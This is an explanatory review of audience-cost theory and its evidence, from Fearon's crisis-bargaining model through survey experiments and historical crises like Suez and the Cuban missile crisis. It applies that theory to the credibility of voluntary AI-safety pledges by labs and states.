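# Audience costs and the credibility of public pledges by AI labs and states

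## The theory: why breaking a public commitment might be costly enough to make it believable

An audience cost is the extra penalty an actor suffers for making a public commitment and breaking it, compared with never having made it. The audience is anyone who sees the commitment and can punish the breach, such as voters, rival elites, employees, customers, investors or other states. The idea comes from the study of international crises, where the political scientist James Fearon used it in 1994 to explain how a government can persuade an adversary that it would really go to war. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces its roots to the 1950s, when the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to argue that states gain credibility by making it hard or impossible for themselves to retreat.

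AI companies and governments now make public promises about AI safety. Many are voluntary, and when no court can enforce a promise, the audience's disapproval of breaking it may be the main reason its maker keeps it. Most are also assurances, or promises not to do something harmful. Fearon and his successors wrote mainly about threats, or commitments to do harm unless the other side gives way, and their reasoning only partly applies to assurances.

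### Why talk is cheap

Suppose two governments dispute a piece of territory, and one announces that it would fight for it. A government that would never fight has every reason to make the same announcement, because it could gain the territory without fighting if the other side believed it. Since both kinds of government can make the announcement equally easily, the listener learns nothing from it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. The listener wants to know the speaker's resolve, meaning how willing it is to accept losses rather than give way, but cannot observe this directly. The standard remedy is a costly signal, an action that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by taking it.

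Slantchev insists in *Military Threats* that being committed is different from being believed. Hitler was bluffing when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and he succeeded because the French thought he would probably fight. Britain and France were not bluffing in 1939, but they still ended up at war.

Cheap talk may have some value. In the model in Trager's (2010) *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can not only stand firm or back down but also arm, find new allies or strike first. A diplomatic statement alone can change what others believe in this model, plausibly because a hostile statement risks provoking a reaction that a bluffer would rather avoid. In many other situations, though, a statement needs further backing to be credible.

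### Fearon's war of attrition

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition between two states that want the same prize. At every moment each can attack, back down or escalate, where escalating just means letting the public confrontation continue. If either attacks, both get their payoff from war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the state that backed down suffers an audience cost that has been growing since the crisis began. In the simplest version, this cost grows in proportion to time. Each leader knows how bad war would be for their own side but has only a probability distribution over how bad it would be for the other.

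Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, suggests one reason the penalty for backing down should grow: the longer a leader holds a hard line, the more people come to believe in it, and the more the leader loses by dropping it. The literature offers several accounts of the penalty itself: voters may refuse to re-elect the leader, the retreat may offend national honour, or other governments may stop believing what the leader says. The last of these damages the actor's reputation for resolve, which is what other states infer from its past conduct about whether it will stand firm. When measuring the penalty, it matters whether people disapprove of the gap between word and deed, which is called an inconsistency cost, or of the policy itself. For example, a voter who wanted a war would be angry not to get it even if the leader had made no promise.

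The penalty for backing down can grow over time until a leader prefers to fight. For example, a leader for whom war would be a loss of 3 would rather back down while the penalty is below 3, but would rather fight once it passes 3. Lock-in is the point at which backing down becomes worse for the leader than carrying out the commitment. If the penalty grows from zero by 1 a week, lock-in comes after three weeks. If it grows by 0.5 a week, lock-in comes after six.

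The leaders who fear war most therefore back down before the penalty for doing so becomes worse for them than war, while those who fear it least never back down. In equilibrium (where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's), there is a moment after which nobody still in the crisis will quit. Until then, each day without a concession raises the odds that the remaining opponent would fight. In Fearon's account, this is how leaders learn each other's true preferences and so discover whether and when attacking is rational.

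In the model, the state with the weaker domestic audience is more likely to back down. The state with the stronger audience faces a larger penalty for backing down at any given moment, so it is more likely to be past lock-in already, and its opponent knows this. Publicly visible military strength and interests have no direct effect once the crisis is under way. Fearon concluded that democracies, whose voters can remove a leader, should be able to signal their intentions more credibly and clearly than authoritarian states, though later work on autocracies has cast doubt on the size of that advantage.

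Özyurt shows that even within the theory a more punishing audience can be a handicap. He keeps Fearon's game but supposes that each state has some probability, *z*, of having a leader who will never back down, while any other leader may bluff. The state whose audience cost grows more slowly has to give in at a faster rate to keep its opponent indifferent between waiting and quitting. So if it has not given in after a while, the opponent more quickly concludes that it never will. With a prize worth *v* and a war that costs *w*, the state whose audience cost grows faster has the upper hand only if *v/w* is greater than *z*/(1 − *z*). For a prize of 6 and a war cost of 3, the advantage switches sides once *z* exceeds two thirds. The handicap comes from how steeply the penalty climbs, and a penalty that is higher from the outset but climbs no faster always helps in his model.

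### Revealing resolve and creating it

A simpler example, with a fixed penalty, shows two things an audience cost can do. A leader can make a public threat over a prize worth 6, or stay out and get 0. The target of a threat either concedes or resists, and if it resists, the leader must fight or back down. War is worth −1 to a resolute leader and −3 to an irresolute one.

Suppose the penalty for backing down is 2. If the target resists, fighting is worth −1 to a resolute leader and −3 to an irresolute one, while backing down is worth −2 to either, so the resolute leader fights and the irresolute leader backs down. An irresolute leader might still bluff in the hope that the target concedes. If the target concedes with probability *p*, the bluff yields 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is better than the 0 from making no threat only when *p* is above 2/(6 + 2), or one quarter. When *p* is lower than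 that, the penalty makes bluffing worse than making no threat, so a threat is good evidence that the leader is resolute.

Let backing down cost 4 instead. Now both leaders fight, since −1 and −3 are each better than −4. The target no longer learns which leader it faces, but it has stopped mattering, because resistance means war either way. Here the penalty has created resolve in a leader who had too little. (Strictly, the penalty of 2 also did some creating. If backing down were free, even the resolute leader would prefer 0 to −1.)

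The penalty for backing down makes a commitment believable only if it exceeds the political cost of following through. If backing down carries a penalty of 4 and going to war a cost of 5, a leader still does better by backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, raise this objection to Michael Tomz's 2007 survey experiment, which found that audience costs exist but did not compare their size with the political costs of war.

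Created resolve is dangerous when the leader has misjudged the target. With the penalty at 4, the irresolute leader gains from making the threat whenever the target's probability of conceding is above one third, but must fight if the target refuses. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, works through a case in which the target is weak with probability two thirds. Both weak and tough challengers commit themselves to fighting, and one crisis in three ends in war. He calls the outcome for the weak challenger "war with regret", because the gamble was sensible but it is too late to retreat once it fails. If both sides gamble this way, two governments that would each have preferred to concede can end up fighting each other. Slantchev adds that the commitment works only if the target sees it and understands the politics behind it, which an autocrat looking at a democracy may not.

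The same inequality applies to an assurance. If a company has promised not to release a risky product, and releasing it would bring a gain of 3, a penalty of 4 will hold the company back but a penalty of 2 will not. A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, whereas the maker of an assurance must keep forgoing the gain for as long as the temptation lasts, and faces the penalty only if somebody notices the breach. Lock-in can lead to an unwanted war when the pledge is a threat, but it is the purpose of an assurance, at least until circumstances change and the promise stops making sense. An escape clause addresses that problem by letting the maker depart from the pledge under stated conditions, but it can also make the audience less sure whether a breach took place. If that doubt cuts the penalty from 4 to 2, the pledge no longer holds the company back.

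### Tying hands and sinking costs

In the economist Michael Spence's classic version of costly signaling, sending the signal is itself costly. Audience costs work differently, as Fearon (1994) notes in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, because sending the signal costs nothing and only backing down afterwards is costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, generalized this into a distinction between tying hands and sinking costs. An actor ties its hands by sending a signal that is costly only if it later breaks the commitment. It sinks costs by sending a signal that is costly at once, whatever it does later; the usual example is mobilizing troops.

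Sunk costs can reveal resolve but cannot create it, because money already spent does not change whether fighting is better than backing down. In one of Slantchev's games, a victory is worth 10, and escalating costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. The weak challenger would be worse off escalating even if it were certain to win, so only the tough one escalates. The defender can therefore tell that a challenger who escalates is tough, and gives way without a war.

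Fearon found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal, meaning that they never create a cost and then fail to respond when challenged. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though the ability to do so creates a greater risk of war. The advantage is fairly intuitive, since a sunk cost is lost even when the threat works, whereas a leader incurs no audience cost if the target concedes or the leader fights. The risk of war is greater because leaders who have tied their hands find it harder to back down.

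Fearon's finding that leaders do not bluff seems to conflict with the example above, where an irresolute leader facing a penalty of 2 may well bluff. The difference is that Fearon's leaders choose how large a penalty to create. If bluffing were worthwhile at some level, targets would discount signals of that size, and a resolute leader would raise the penalty until imitation was no longer worthwhile. A leader who cannot raise the penalty cannot deter imitation this way. Fearon himself found it puzzling that this logic does not rule out bluffing in every real case, and Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing returns when a signal both costs money now and raises the chance of winning later, as mobilization does.

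Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's two types of costly signal belong to a set of four. The four differ in when the signaler incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the signaler does afterwards.

| | Cost falls whatever the signaler does | Cost depends on whether the signaler follows through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
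| Paid later | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

Building a nuclear base in an ally's country is a sunk cost, and running it for decades is an installment cost. Unlike a sunk cost, an installment cost depends on the signaler continuing to pay, so a promise of future spending may need some hand-tying of its own to be credible. Reducible costs are those the signaler pays now and recovers, in whole or part, by following through. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation did little to improve the odds of winning a war, but it made a war less costly to fight and so made the threat to fight more believable.

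Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war against Country Z over territory, with a signal that cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Every type of signal raised credibility when the cost was 10, but only reducible costs raised it when the cost was 2. The scenario deliberately left out country names and history, so the result shows how people reason from a stated cost, but real audiences are rarely told the cost.

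### When the penalty is too small

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when no large penalty is available. In its model, a defender holds a prize that a challenger may try to seize. A resolute defender would fight for the prize even with no audience cost, while an irresolute one would not. Some challengers want the prize so badly that even certain war will not deter them.

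Suppose the irresolute defender has the same payoffs as before (prize 6, war −3), and a quarter of challengers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight. An irresolute defender who poses as resolute then keeps the prize a quarter of the time, and otherwise backs down and incurs the penalty. A penalty of 2 is just enough to cancel the expected gain from posing. Spending only 1.5 up front has the same effect, because the defender pays it every time but incurs the penalty only three times in four. If half of all challengers can be deterred, it takes a penalty of 6 to cancel the gain. But at a penalty of 3 the irresolute defender already prefers fighting to backing down, so the pledge locks the defender into fighting before the penalty is large enough to discourage posing.

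If the defender can create a penalty as large as the lower of those two thresholds, audience costs beat money spent up front, as Fearon found. If the largest available penalty is smaller than that, the ranking can reverse. The irresolute defender then bluffs at least some of the time and is sometimes caught, and because challengers know this, they test resolute defenders too. If the penalty is small enough and resolute defenders are rare enough, spending money up front serves the defender better, because failed bluffs are common and few defenders spend the money. A somewhat larger penalty can even leave the defender worse off if it is still too small to discourage bluffing and only increases the loss when a bluff fails.

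Sawada and colleagues also propose a less expensive way to signal resolve by spending money. Before learning how much it will care about a future dispute, the defender binds itself, by law or through an automated system, to a rule that specifies which costly action it will take in each case. Because the rule prevents irresolute defenders from imitating resolute ones, the action only has to be visible, not expensive. With this kind of commitment, spending money up front works better than limited audience costs, however likely defenders are to be resolute. These rankings depend on the paper's stated assumptions about how challengers' valuations are distributed and that small signals are available.

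However, the paper also finds that audience costs never make war less likely than spending money up front does, and that they make it more likely either when they are large enough to lock irresolute defenders into fighting or when they are too small to stop bluffs. By contrast, *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2013) finds that in a richer bargaining model, small audience costs can reduce the risk of war by giving a leader bargaining leverage, without conveying any information about resolve.

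### Why punished leaders are hard to find

This theory is hard to test by studying leaders who broke public commitments and suffered for it, because of a selection effect. Leaders avoid commitments they expect to be punished for breaking, so the heaviest punishments are rarely seen. In the worked example, a leader facing a penalty of 4 never backs down after a threat, so that penalty is never observed. A leader facing a penalty of 2 sometimes bluffs, gets caught and is punished. A historian who averaged over punished leaders would find a typical audience cost of 2 and no evidence of the larger one.

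Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, made the argument precise with a formal model and simulated data. Observed cases understate both the average audience cost across all leaders and the gap between democracies and other regimes, because the leaders with the most to lose take the most care to avoid incurring these costs. Selection also distorts the record of which threats succeed. In his paper on the balance of power and interests, Fearon points out that when a defender visibly cares a lot about an issue, only determined challengers will threaten the defender. The defender's counterthreats should then fail more often, even though its resolve is real.

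So a shortage of punished leaders is weak evidence against audience costs, and no evidence for them, since few leaders would be punished if audience costs didn't exist either. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, report that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. To get around the problem, they model how leaders who foresee punishment would behave, then estimate what size of penalty best fits the disputes that countries start, abandon and escalate. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, use a similar method to estimate penalties that leaders never incurred. The accuracy of such estimates depends on how well the model describes the crisis.

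## Survey experiments: do people punish leaders who break their word?

A survey experiment avoids the selection effect because the researcher, rather than the leader, decides whether the leader makes a commitment and whether he or she breaks it. The researcher writes two versions of a crisis, one in which a president makes a threat and drops it and one in which the president makes no threat. A computer randomly assigns each person one version to read. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, politics and everything else, so if one group thinks worse of the president, the cause is almost certainly the difference between the stories.

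### The first experiment

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used a survey experiment to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs. In 2004, 1,127 American adults read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbor. In half of the stories the president stayed out, and in the other half the president threatened to use force but did nothing when the invasion went on. Both versions ended with the invader in control. Tomz also randomly varied the invader's regime, motives and strength, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and the economy, so that the result would not depend on one kind of crisis.

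*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009) reports that 49% of people who read about an empty threat disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that the president had stayed out. The difference is 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). About half of those who read about the empty threat still did not disapprove.

Other respondents read versions in which the president went further before backing down. The penalty increased with the level of escalation, but only once American forces were fighting. As Trager and Vavreck point out, adding a display of force to the verbal threat did not raise it. This fits poorly with Fearon's war of attrition model, in which the penalty has to grow during the confrontation, before any fighting starts.

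Tomz also asked people why they disapproved. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72% of them objected to the president saying one thing and doing another, or 61% excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and a minority simply valued honesty. People's explanations of their own opinions are fairly weak evidence, though. In Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a co-author of a later experiment argues instead that people mainly judge whether the leader seems competent, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs.

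### Broken word or unwelcome policy?

Tomz's two presidents differ in more than consistency, because only one of them threatened war. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, points out that a dove might dislike the threat itself and a hawk might dislike the failure to fight, even if neither cares whether the president kept his word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate the inconsistency cost from a penalty for belligerence, meaning disapproval of the threat to use force. They found that audiences impose both, in proportions that depend heavily on who the leader's constituents are. If so, only part of the 16 points reflects how much people care about consistency.

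Chaudoin's own experiment used trade, where a broken commitment involves no threat. About 3,500 Americans read that a European company was underselling an American maker of metal brackets, and that the president decided to restrict imports to save jobs. Some also read that the restrictions would violate free trade agreements and that Europe would sue. Approval was 68.8% without this information and 58.0% with it.

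Chaudoin then divided people by their views on trade. Approval fell by 14.0 points among those with no opinion, 5.2 among supporters of free trade and 6.3 among opponents. The first drop was borderline significant (p = 0.059), and the other two were not statistically significant. He concludes that people with firm views about a policy react to the policy, and that a broken commitment mostly affects people without firm views. That seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. A rough calculation from his p-values suggests that the gap between the first drop and the other two could easily be chance. A bare assertion that restrictions would have "adverse consequences" also lowered approval by 7.6 points among people with no opinion, so some of the 14-point drop may be a reaction to hearing any criticism.

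A follow-up experiment gives Chaudoin's argument firmer support. He asked half of the participants leading questions about imports and job losses before they read the story. News of the broken agreement then lowered approval by only 2.4 points in this group, compared with about 10 in the other.

Policy preferences can also make a broken commitment look worse. In *Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs*, 657 American adults read about a president who threatened Kazakhstan with either sanctions or troops after it invaded Uzbekistan. On a scale from 0 to 10, approval was 7.20 for a president who imposed the promised sanctions and 3.80 for one who did not. The figures for troops were 6.04 and 4.82. A president who drops a threat of sanctions both breaks a promise and withholds a policy that people rather liked, so we can't tell from approval ratings alone how much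 each lowered approval.

### Wording, war and excuses

Trager and Vavreck, who objected that Tomz had not compared the penalty with the political damage of going to war, ran two experiments to measure both. In the first, with 10,400 people in 2006, 40% approved of a president who stayed out of a conflict. Approval was 25% for a president who had said the United States "will not tolerate" the invasion and then let it happen, and 16% for one who had said the American military would prevent it. Breaking the specific commitment therefore lowered approval by 24 points, compared with 15 for the vague one, which suggests that presidents can control the size of the penalty by choosing their words, even before any fighting.

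The second experiment, with 2,500 people in 2008, added two scenarios in which the president fought a war that killed over 4,000 American troops. A president who made a specific threat and backed down got 24% approval. One who fought and failed to drive out the invader got 40%, and one who fought and won got 55%. On these figures, a president who has made a specific threat would rather lose a war than back down, which is the kind of lock-in Fearon described. However, reading one sentence about 4,000 deaths is different from living through a year of them, so the experiment probably understates the political damage from a lost war.

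The president's party made no difference to the basic penalty for backing down, but it did affect disapproval after a lost war, which was 53% for a Republican president and 34% for a Democratic one. A Democrat therefore had more to gain by fighting on instead of backing down. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition and found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for empty threats.

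A good excuse may protect a leader who backs down better than party loyalty does. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had some people read that the president had backed down because of new information. According to Chaudoin, backing down without that explanation lowered approval by about 22 points. When the explanation was given, 39% approved of the president, compared with 33% when the president had never got involved, but this difference was not statistically significant.

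Trager and Vavreck also tested an excuse, but it had no effect. Their president said that using force was not in American interests at the time and promised diplomatic pressure instead. In the version that Levy and colleagues later adapted from Levendusky and Horowitz, participants read that new information had arrived and that military experts agreed with the president. The experiments differ in other ways, but people may forgive a change of course more readily when someone else vouches for the leader's reason. An escape clause that lets only the pledge's maker judge new evidence may not earn the same forgiveness.

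### Promises of restraint

All the military experiments so far concern threats, whereas most AI pledges are assurances. Levy and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people also punish a leader who promises restraint and then breaks that promise. In 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online and gave them a story similar to Tomz's, in which the president either threatened to intervene or said the United States would stay out. The president then either sent troops or did not. The table shows the percentage who approved.

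| | Did not send troops | Sent troops |
|---|---|---|
| Had said the US would stay out | 51% | 41% |
| Had threatened to intervene | 29% | 53% |

People punished leaders for breaking either kind of pledge, but less for breaking a promise to stay out. Leaders who threatened to go in and then stayed out scored 22 points lower than those who promised to stay out and did. Leaders who promised to stay out and then went in scored 12 points lower (95% interval 4 to 19) than those who threatened to go in and did.

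Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. People were more inclined to assume that a president who went in after all had learned something new. They may also have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now," in which case sending troops later would not clearly break the promise. Kertzer and Brutger's distinction suggests a third reason. If the effects add up, the four figures in the table fit an inconsistency cost of 17 points in both directions, plus a separate cost of 5 points for having made a threat. The threat cost raises the penalty for backing out (17 + 5 = 22). It reduces the measured penalty for going in (17 − 5 = 12) because the president who kept their word in that comparison had made a threat, which lowered their approval. This calculation uses only four approval ratings, each with a margin of error of about five points, but it shows that the smaller penalty need not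 mean people take assurances less seriously.

New information also affected the two cases differently. Approval for dropping the threat rose from 29% to 65%, well above the 51% for staying out all along. Approval for breaking the promise to stay out rose from 41% to 51%, about level with the 53% for going in as threatened. When the president gave no explanation, the share of people who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by a similar amount in both cases, more than 30 points.

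There are two reasons to be careful with the 12 points. First, the experiment compared the president who broke a commitment with one who had made the opposite commitment and kept it. The proper baseline for an audience cost would be a president who said nothing and then sent troops, but no participant read about one. Second, the result has failed to replicate. Takei and Paolino, in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for dropping a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. They suggest that the penalty may depend on the period or context. Kai Quek did find in a 2017 experiment that people punished leaders for breaking a commitment to peace, so the evidence on domestic penalties for broken assurances is mixed.

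Foreign audiences can also punish a broken assurance. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from China's earlier commitment to a "peaceful rise" or Japan's to military restraint. This is closer to the right comparison because the harmful act is the same in both versions, and only whether respondents know about a broken promise differs.

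Learning of the broken commitment reduced the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points and not quite statistically significant, although a finer four-point scale showed a small, significant decline. Takei also asked about support for the policy change, trust in the government and in the citizens, and willingness to work with the government. Only three of these eight comparisons (four for each country) showed a significant loss, and none of the three concerned willingness to work with the government. People may therefore stop believing an actor's promises but remain willing to work with it.

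### Other countries, leaders and adversaries

Most of these participants were American, which is typical of the field. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, counted 369 experimental studies of international relations in six leading journals and found that nearly 60% used American subjects. They then ran four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, at the same time in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The results of all four generalized well across these countries. In Brazil, for example, the estimated audience cost was more than ten times its standard error, according to the paper's supplement. This is good evidence that people outside the United States also penalize leaders for empty threats, but the replication did not cover broken assurances.

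All seven countries are democracies. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) note in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* that experiments in China and Russia suggest people there also disapprove of empty threats. It is less clear what an autocrat loses when the public disapproves.

A penalty can influence leaders and their adversaries only if they expect it. In 2006, Tomz and three students put his scenario to 47 British members of parliament. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% predicted that most British voters would disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. Because the sample was so small, the interval around this 44-point difference is wide, from 19 to 66 points. In Tomz's American sample, slightly less than half of the public disapproved of an empty threat, so politicians may fear a harsher reaction than they would get, which would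 help to keep them to their word until someone broke it and saw the milder reaction.

Adversaries seem to expect a penalty as well. Takei and colleagues asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to imagine that a foreign country had demanded the removal of an American military base. Respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that country's people would approve of their leader if the leader threatened force and then did nothing than if the leader made no threat. This drop and the credibility gained by making the threat were both about the same for a dictator as for an elected leader, so the study did not find the democratic advantage Fearon expected.

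### What a survey leaves out

Experiments of this kind ensure that every respondent knows about both the commitment and the breach. In real life, somebody has to remember what the leader said, notice that the leader has done something else, and tell people who may not be paying attention. Tomz's survey, like Trager and Vavreck's, even repeated the facts of the story above the questions so that respondents would remember them when answering. This is a sensible way to learn what informed people think, but it doesn't measure how many people would be informed.

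Chaudoin's survey suggests that people forget quickly. At the end, he asked participants to pick from four options the argument they had read against the import restrictions. A third of those who had read about the broken trade agreement chose the wrong one, though the survey took only nine and a half minutes on average. A company or government may break a pledge years after making it, when many people may have forgotten it.

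Participants also don't hear the leader's allies defend the decision or opponents attack it. Trager and Vavreck concede that the reactions of other politicians and the media would probably leave a president with less control over the penalty than their results suggest. The real penalty might be larger than in a survey if a rival repeats the charge every day for a month, and there might be no penalty if no rival wants to mention the breach.

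Finally, people who disapprove of a leader may not act on it. A participant who ticks "disapprove" gives up nothing, while someone who votes against a leader gives up whatever else that leader offers. Tomz found an especially strong penalty among politically active citizens, who are the most likely to act, but he measured their opinions, not their votes. None of these experiments measured whether employees resigned, customers left or investors sold, which are the penalties an AI company would have most reason to fear.

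## Crisis histories and dispute data: do audience costs show up in practice?

Researchers who study real crises can check whether people noticed that a leader had dropped a threat, whether they cared, and whether they acted on it, all of which a survey leaves out. The usual method is process tracing, which uses polls, speeches, newspapers and private records to work out, step by step, why each side acted as it did. Schultz recommended it as a way around the selection effect, because a leader who fears a penalty may leave evidence of that fear even if the penalty never comes.

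### Four doubtful assumptions

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that audience costs can decide a crisis only if four things are true. Leaders must want to lock themselves in instead of staying flexible. The public must care whether words match deeds, whatever it thinks of the policy. The penalty must be separate from the damage to national honour that giving way would cause even if the leader had made no threat. And the threatened government must understand that the leader faces a penalty and expect it to matter.

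They doubt all four. On lock-in, they cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises in which Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no leader who used a threat to create a commitment that did not already exist. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums almost always intended to fight anyway. Others preferred phrases like "grave consequences", which left open what they would do and when. Vague wording is prudent because a leader in a crisis is still learning how much the other side cares. It also leaves a way out, since the leader can later argue that the threat did not cover the opponent's action, or that a token gesture fulfilled it. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, a vague threat still carried a penalty, but a smaller one than a specific threat did.

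Snyder and Borghard borrow Schelling's point about honour that someone who declines a public challenge to a game of chicken has already played and lost. A leader who lets a rival seize something valuable looks weak whether or not the leader made a threat beforehand. Psychologists have also found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character instead of the pressures on it. A government that makes this mistake when it receives a threat may not notice that the rival's voters have made it hard for the rival to back down.

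### Choosing the crises

Snyder and Borghard searched a standard catalogue of international crises for democracies that had threatened authoritarian states. They wanted cases that the theory should easily explain, with either a clear ultimatum or signs that the leader worried about looking inconsistent at home. They found no clear example of the ideal case, in which a public opposed military action but still punished its leader for not following through on a threat to take it. They studied four crises closely: Suez in 1956, the Sino-Indian War and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the Iran hostage crisis of 1979–81.

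They considered only threats made during a crisis, not commitments made well in advance, and took no position on promises. Both limits matter for AI pledges because these are promises, often made long before companies are tempted to break them.

### Suez

In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had run. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, decided to restore Western control, by force if necessary. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, feared that Nasser's success would encourage the rebellion in Algeria, and his government secretly invited Israel to invade Egypt to give Britain and France a pretext to intervene.

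Israel invaded Egypt on October 29. Britain and France then issued an ultimatum that gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to pull back ten miles from the canal and required Egypt to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. If either refused, they would intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance". Egypt refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and several days later a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. The Soviet Union threatened missile attacks on London, Paris and Tel Aviv, and the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars when the pound was already in trouble. Britain and France had made an exceptionally clear threat but failed to enforce it, and on November 6 they declared a ceasefire and began to withdraw.

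Neither government suffered much for this at home. In September, 49% of the British public opposed sending Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops and 34% supported it. On November 1–2, with the bombing under way, 44% thought military action was wrong and 37% thought it was right. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with Eden's handling of the situation. By December, opinion had shifted in favor of the military action (49% to 36%), but 53% thought accepting the ceasefire had been right, while 34% wanted to fight on. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, though some hawks in his party may have gently pushed him. The Conservatives increased their majority at the next election.

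Critics attacked the policy rather than the gap between the ultimatum and what followed. Labour objected to using force at all, and others objected that Eden had lied to Parliament about colluding with Israel. Some Conservatives condemned the withdrawal, but they had wanted a hard line from the start, and only 15 of them abstained in the later confidence vote. In France, Mollet won a confidence vote by 325 to 210. He had wanted to continue the operation and stopped because Britain did, so French hawks had little reason to blame him.

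Nasser does not seem to have thought the ultimatum would stop Eden from backing down. His adviser Mohammed Heikal wrote that Nasser cancelled plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war after seeing film of a huge antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square. Eden's accountability to the public therefore made his threat less credible. This fits a different theory of Schultz's, that a democracy's threats are believable when the opposition party supports them.

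One objection is that Britain did carry out part of its threat. Snyder and Borghard reply that a token use of force should increase the penalty, as it did in Tomz's experiment, and that nobody in Britain argued that the landing had fulfilled the ultimatum. A better objection is that Suez shows only the net effect of backing down. Some voters may have disliked the inconsistency but been more relieved that the fighting had stopped. American pressure also gave Eden an excuse that did not depend on his own word. But a leader deciding whether to back down has to consider the net effect, and at Suez it was not enough to make fighting on the better choice.

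### Iran, India and Cuba

President Carter suffered politically after failing to free the American hostages in Iran, but the timing suggests that voters were punishing his policy rather than an unfulfilled threat. His approval rating rose from 32% to 61% in the first weeks of the crisis. By January 1980, 58% of Americans wanted stronger action, but he waited until April to threaten military action if sanctions failed. A rescue mission failed disastrously a week later, and he lost the election that November. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions had fallen short of his threats. They note, however, that pollsters never asked about this, so the absence of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems.

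The case of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, fits the theory less well than it first seems to. In 1959 he published his uncompromising letters to China about the two countries' disputed border, which caused a public outcry, and he reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up territory. But he held hawkish views throughout, and public interest in the border had died down by the end of 1960, when he made the decision that did most to bring on the war, sending troops forward. Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to win.

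The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest evidence of a leader worrying about an unfulfilled threat. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned the missiles were there, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care, because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. He and his brother Robert agreed that the president would have been impeached if he hadn't acted.

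It is hard to know how much of this fear came from the warning. About 70% of the public already wanted tougher action against Cuba, and Kennedy's national security adviser later claimed that the president had issued the warning to satisfy critics at home. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the United States had said only that it would act, so a blockade might be enough. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ignored his foreign minister's prediction that the missiles would cause a "political explosion" in the United States. Snyder and Borghard conclude that Kennedy's domestic politics were not the reason Khrushchev withdrew them.

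Some researchers think domestic audience costs appear mainly when a hawkish public has pushed a leader into making a threat. Those are also the cases where it is hardest to tell whether the public is punishing the leader for inconsistency or for a weak policy.

### What silence in the record means

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which reviewed about a dozen crises between great powers. *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) summarizes Trachtenberg's argument as three claims: democratic leaders avoid public commitments because they want to keep their freedom of action, opponents pay little attention to the commitments leaders make, and other factors better explain who wins.

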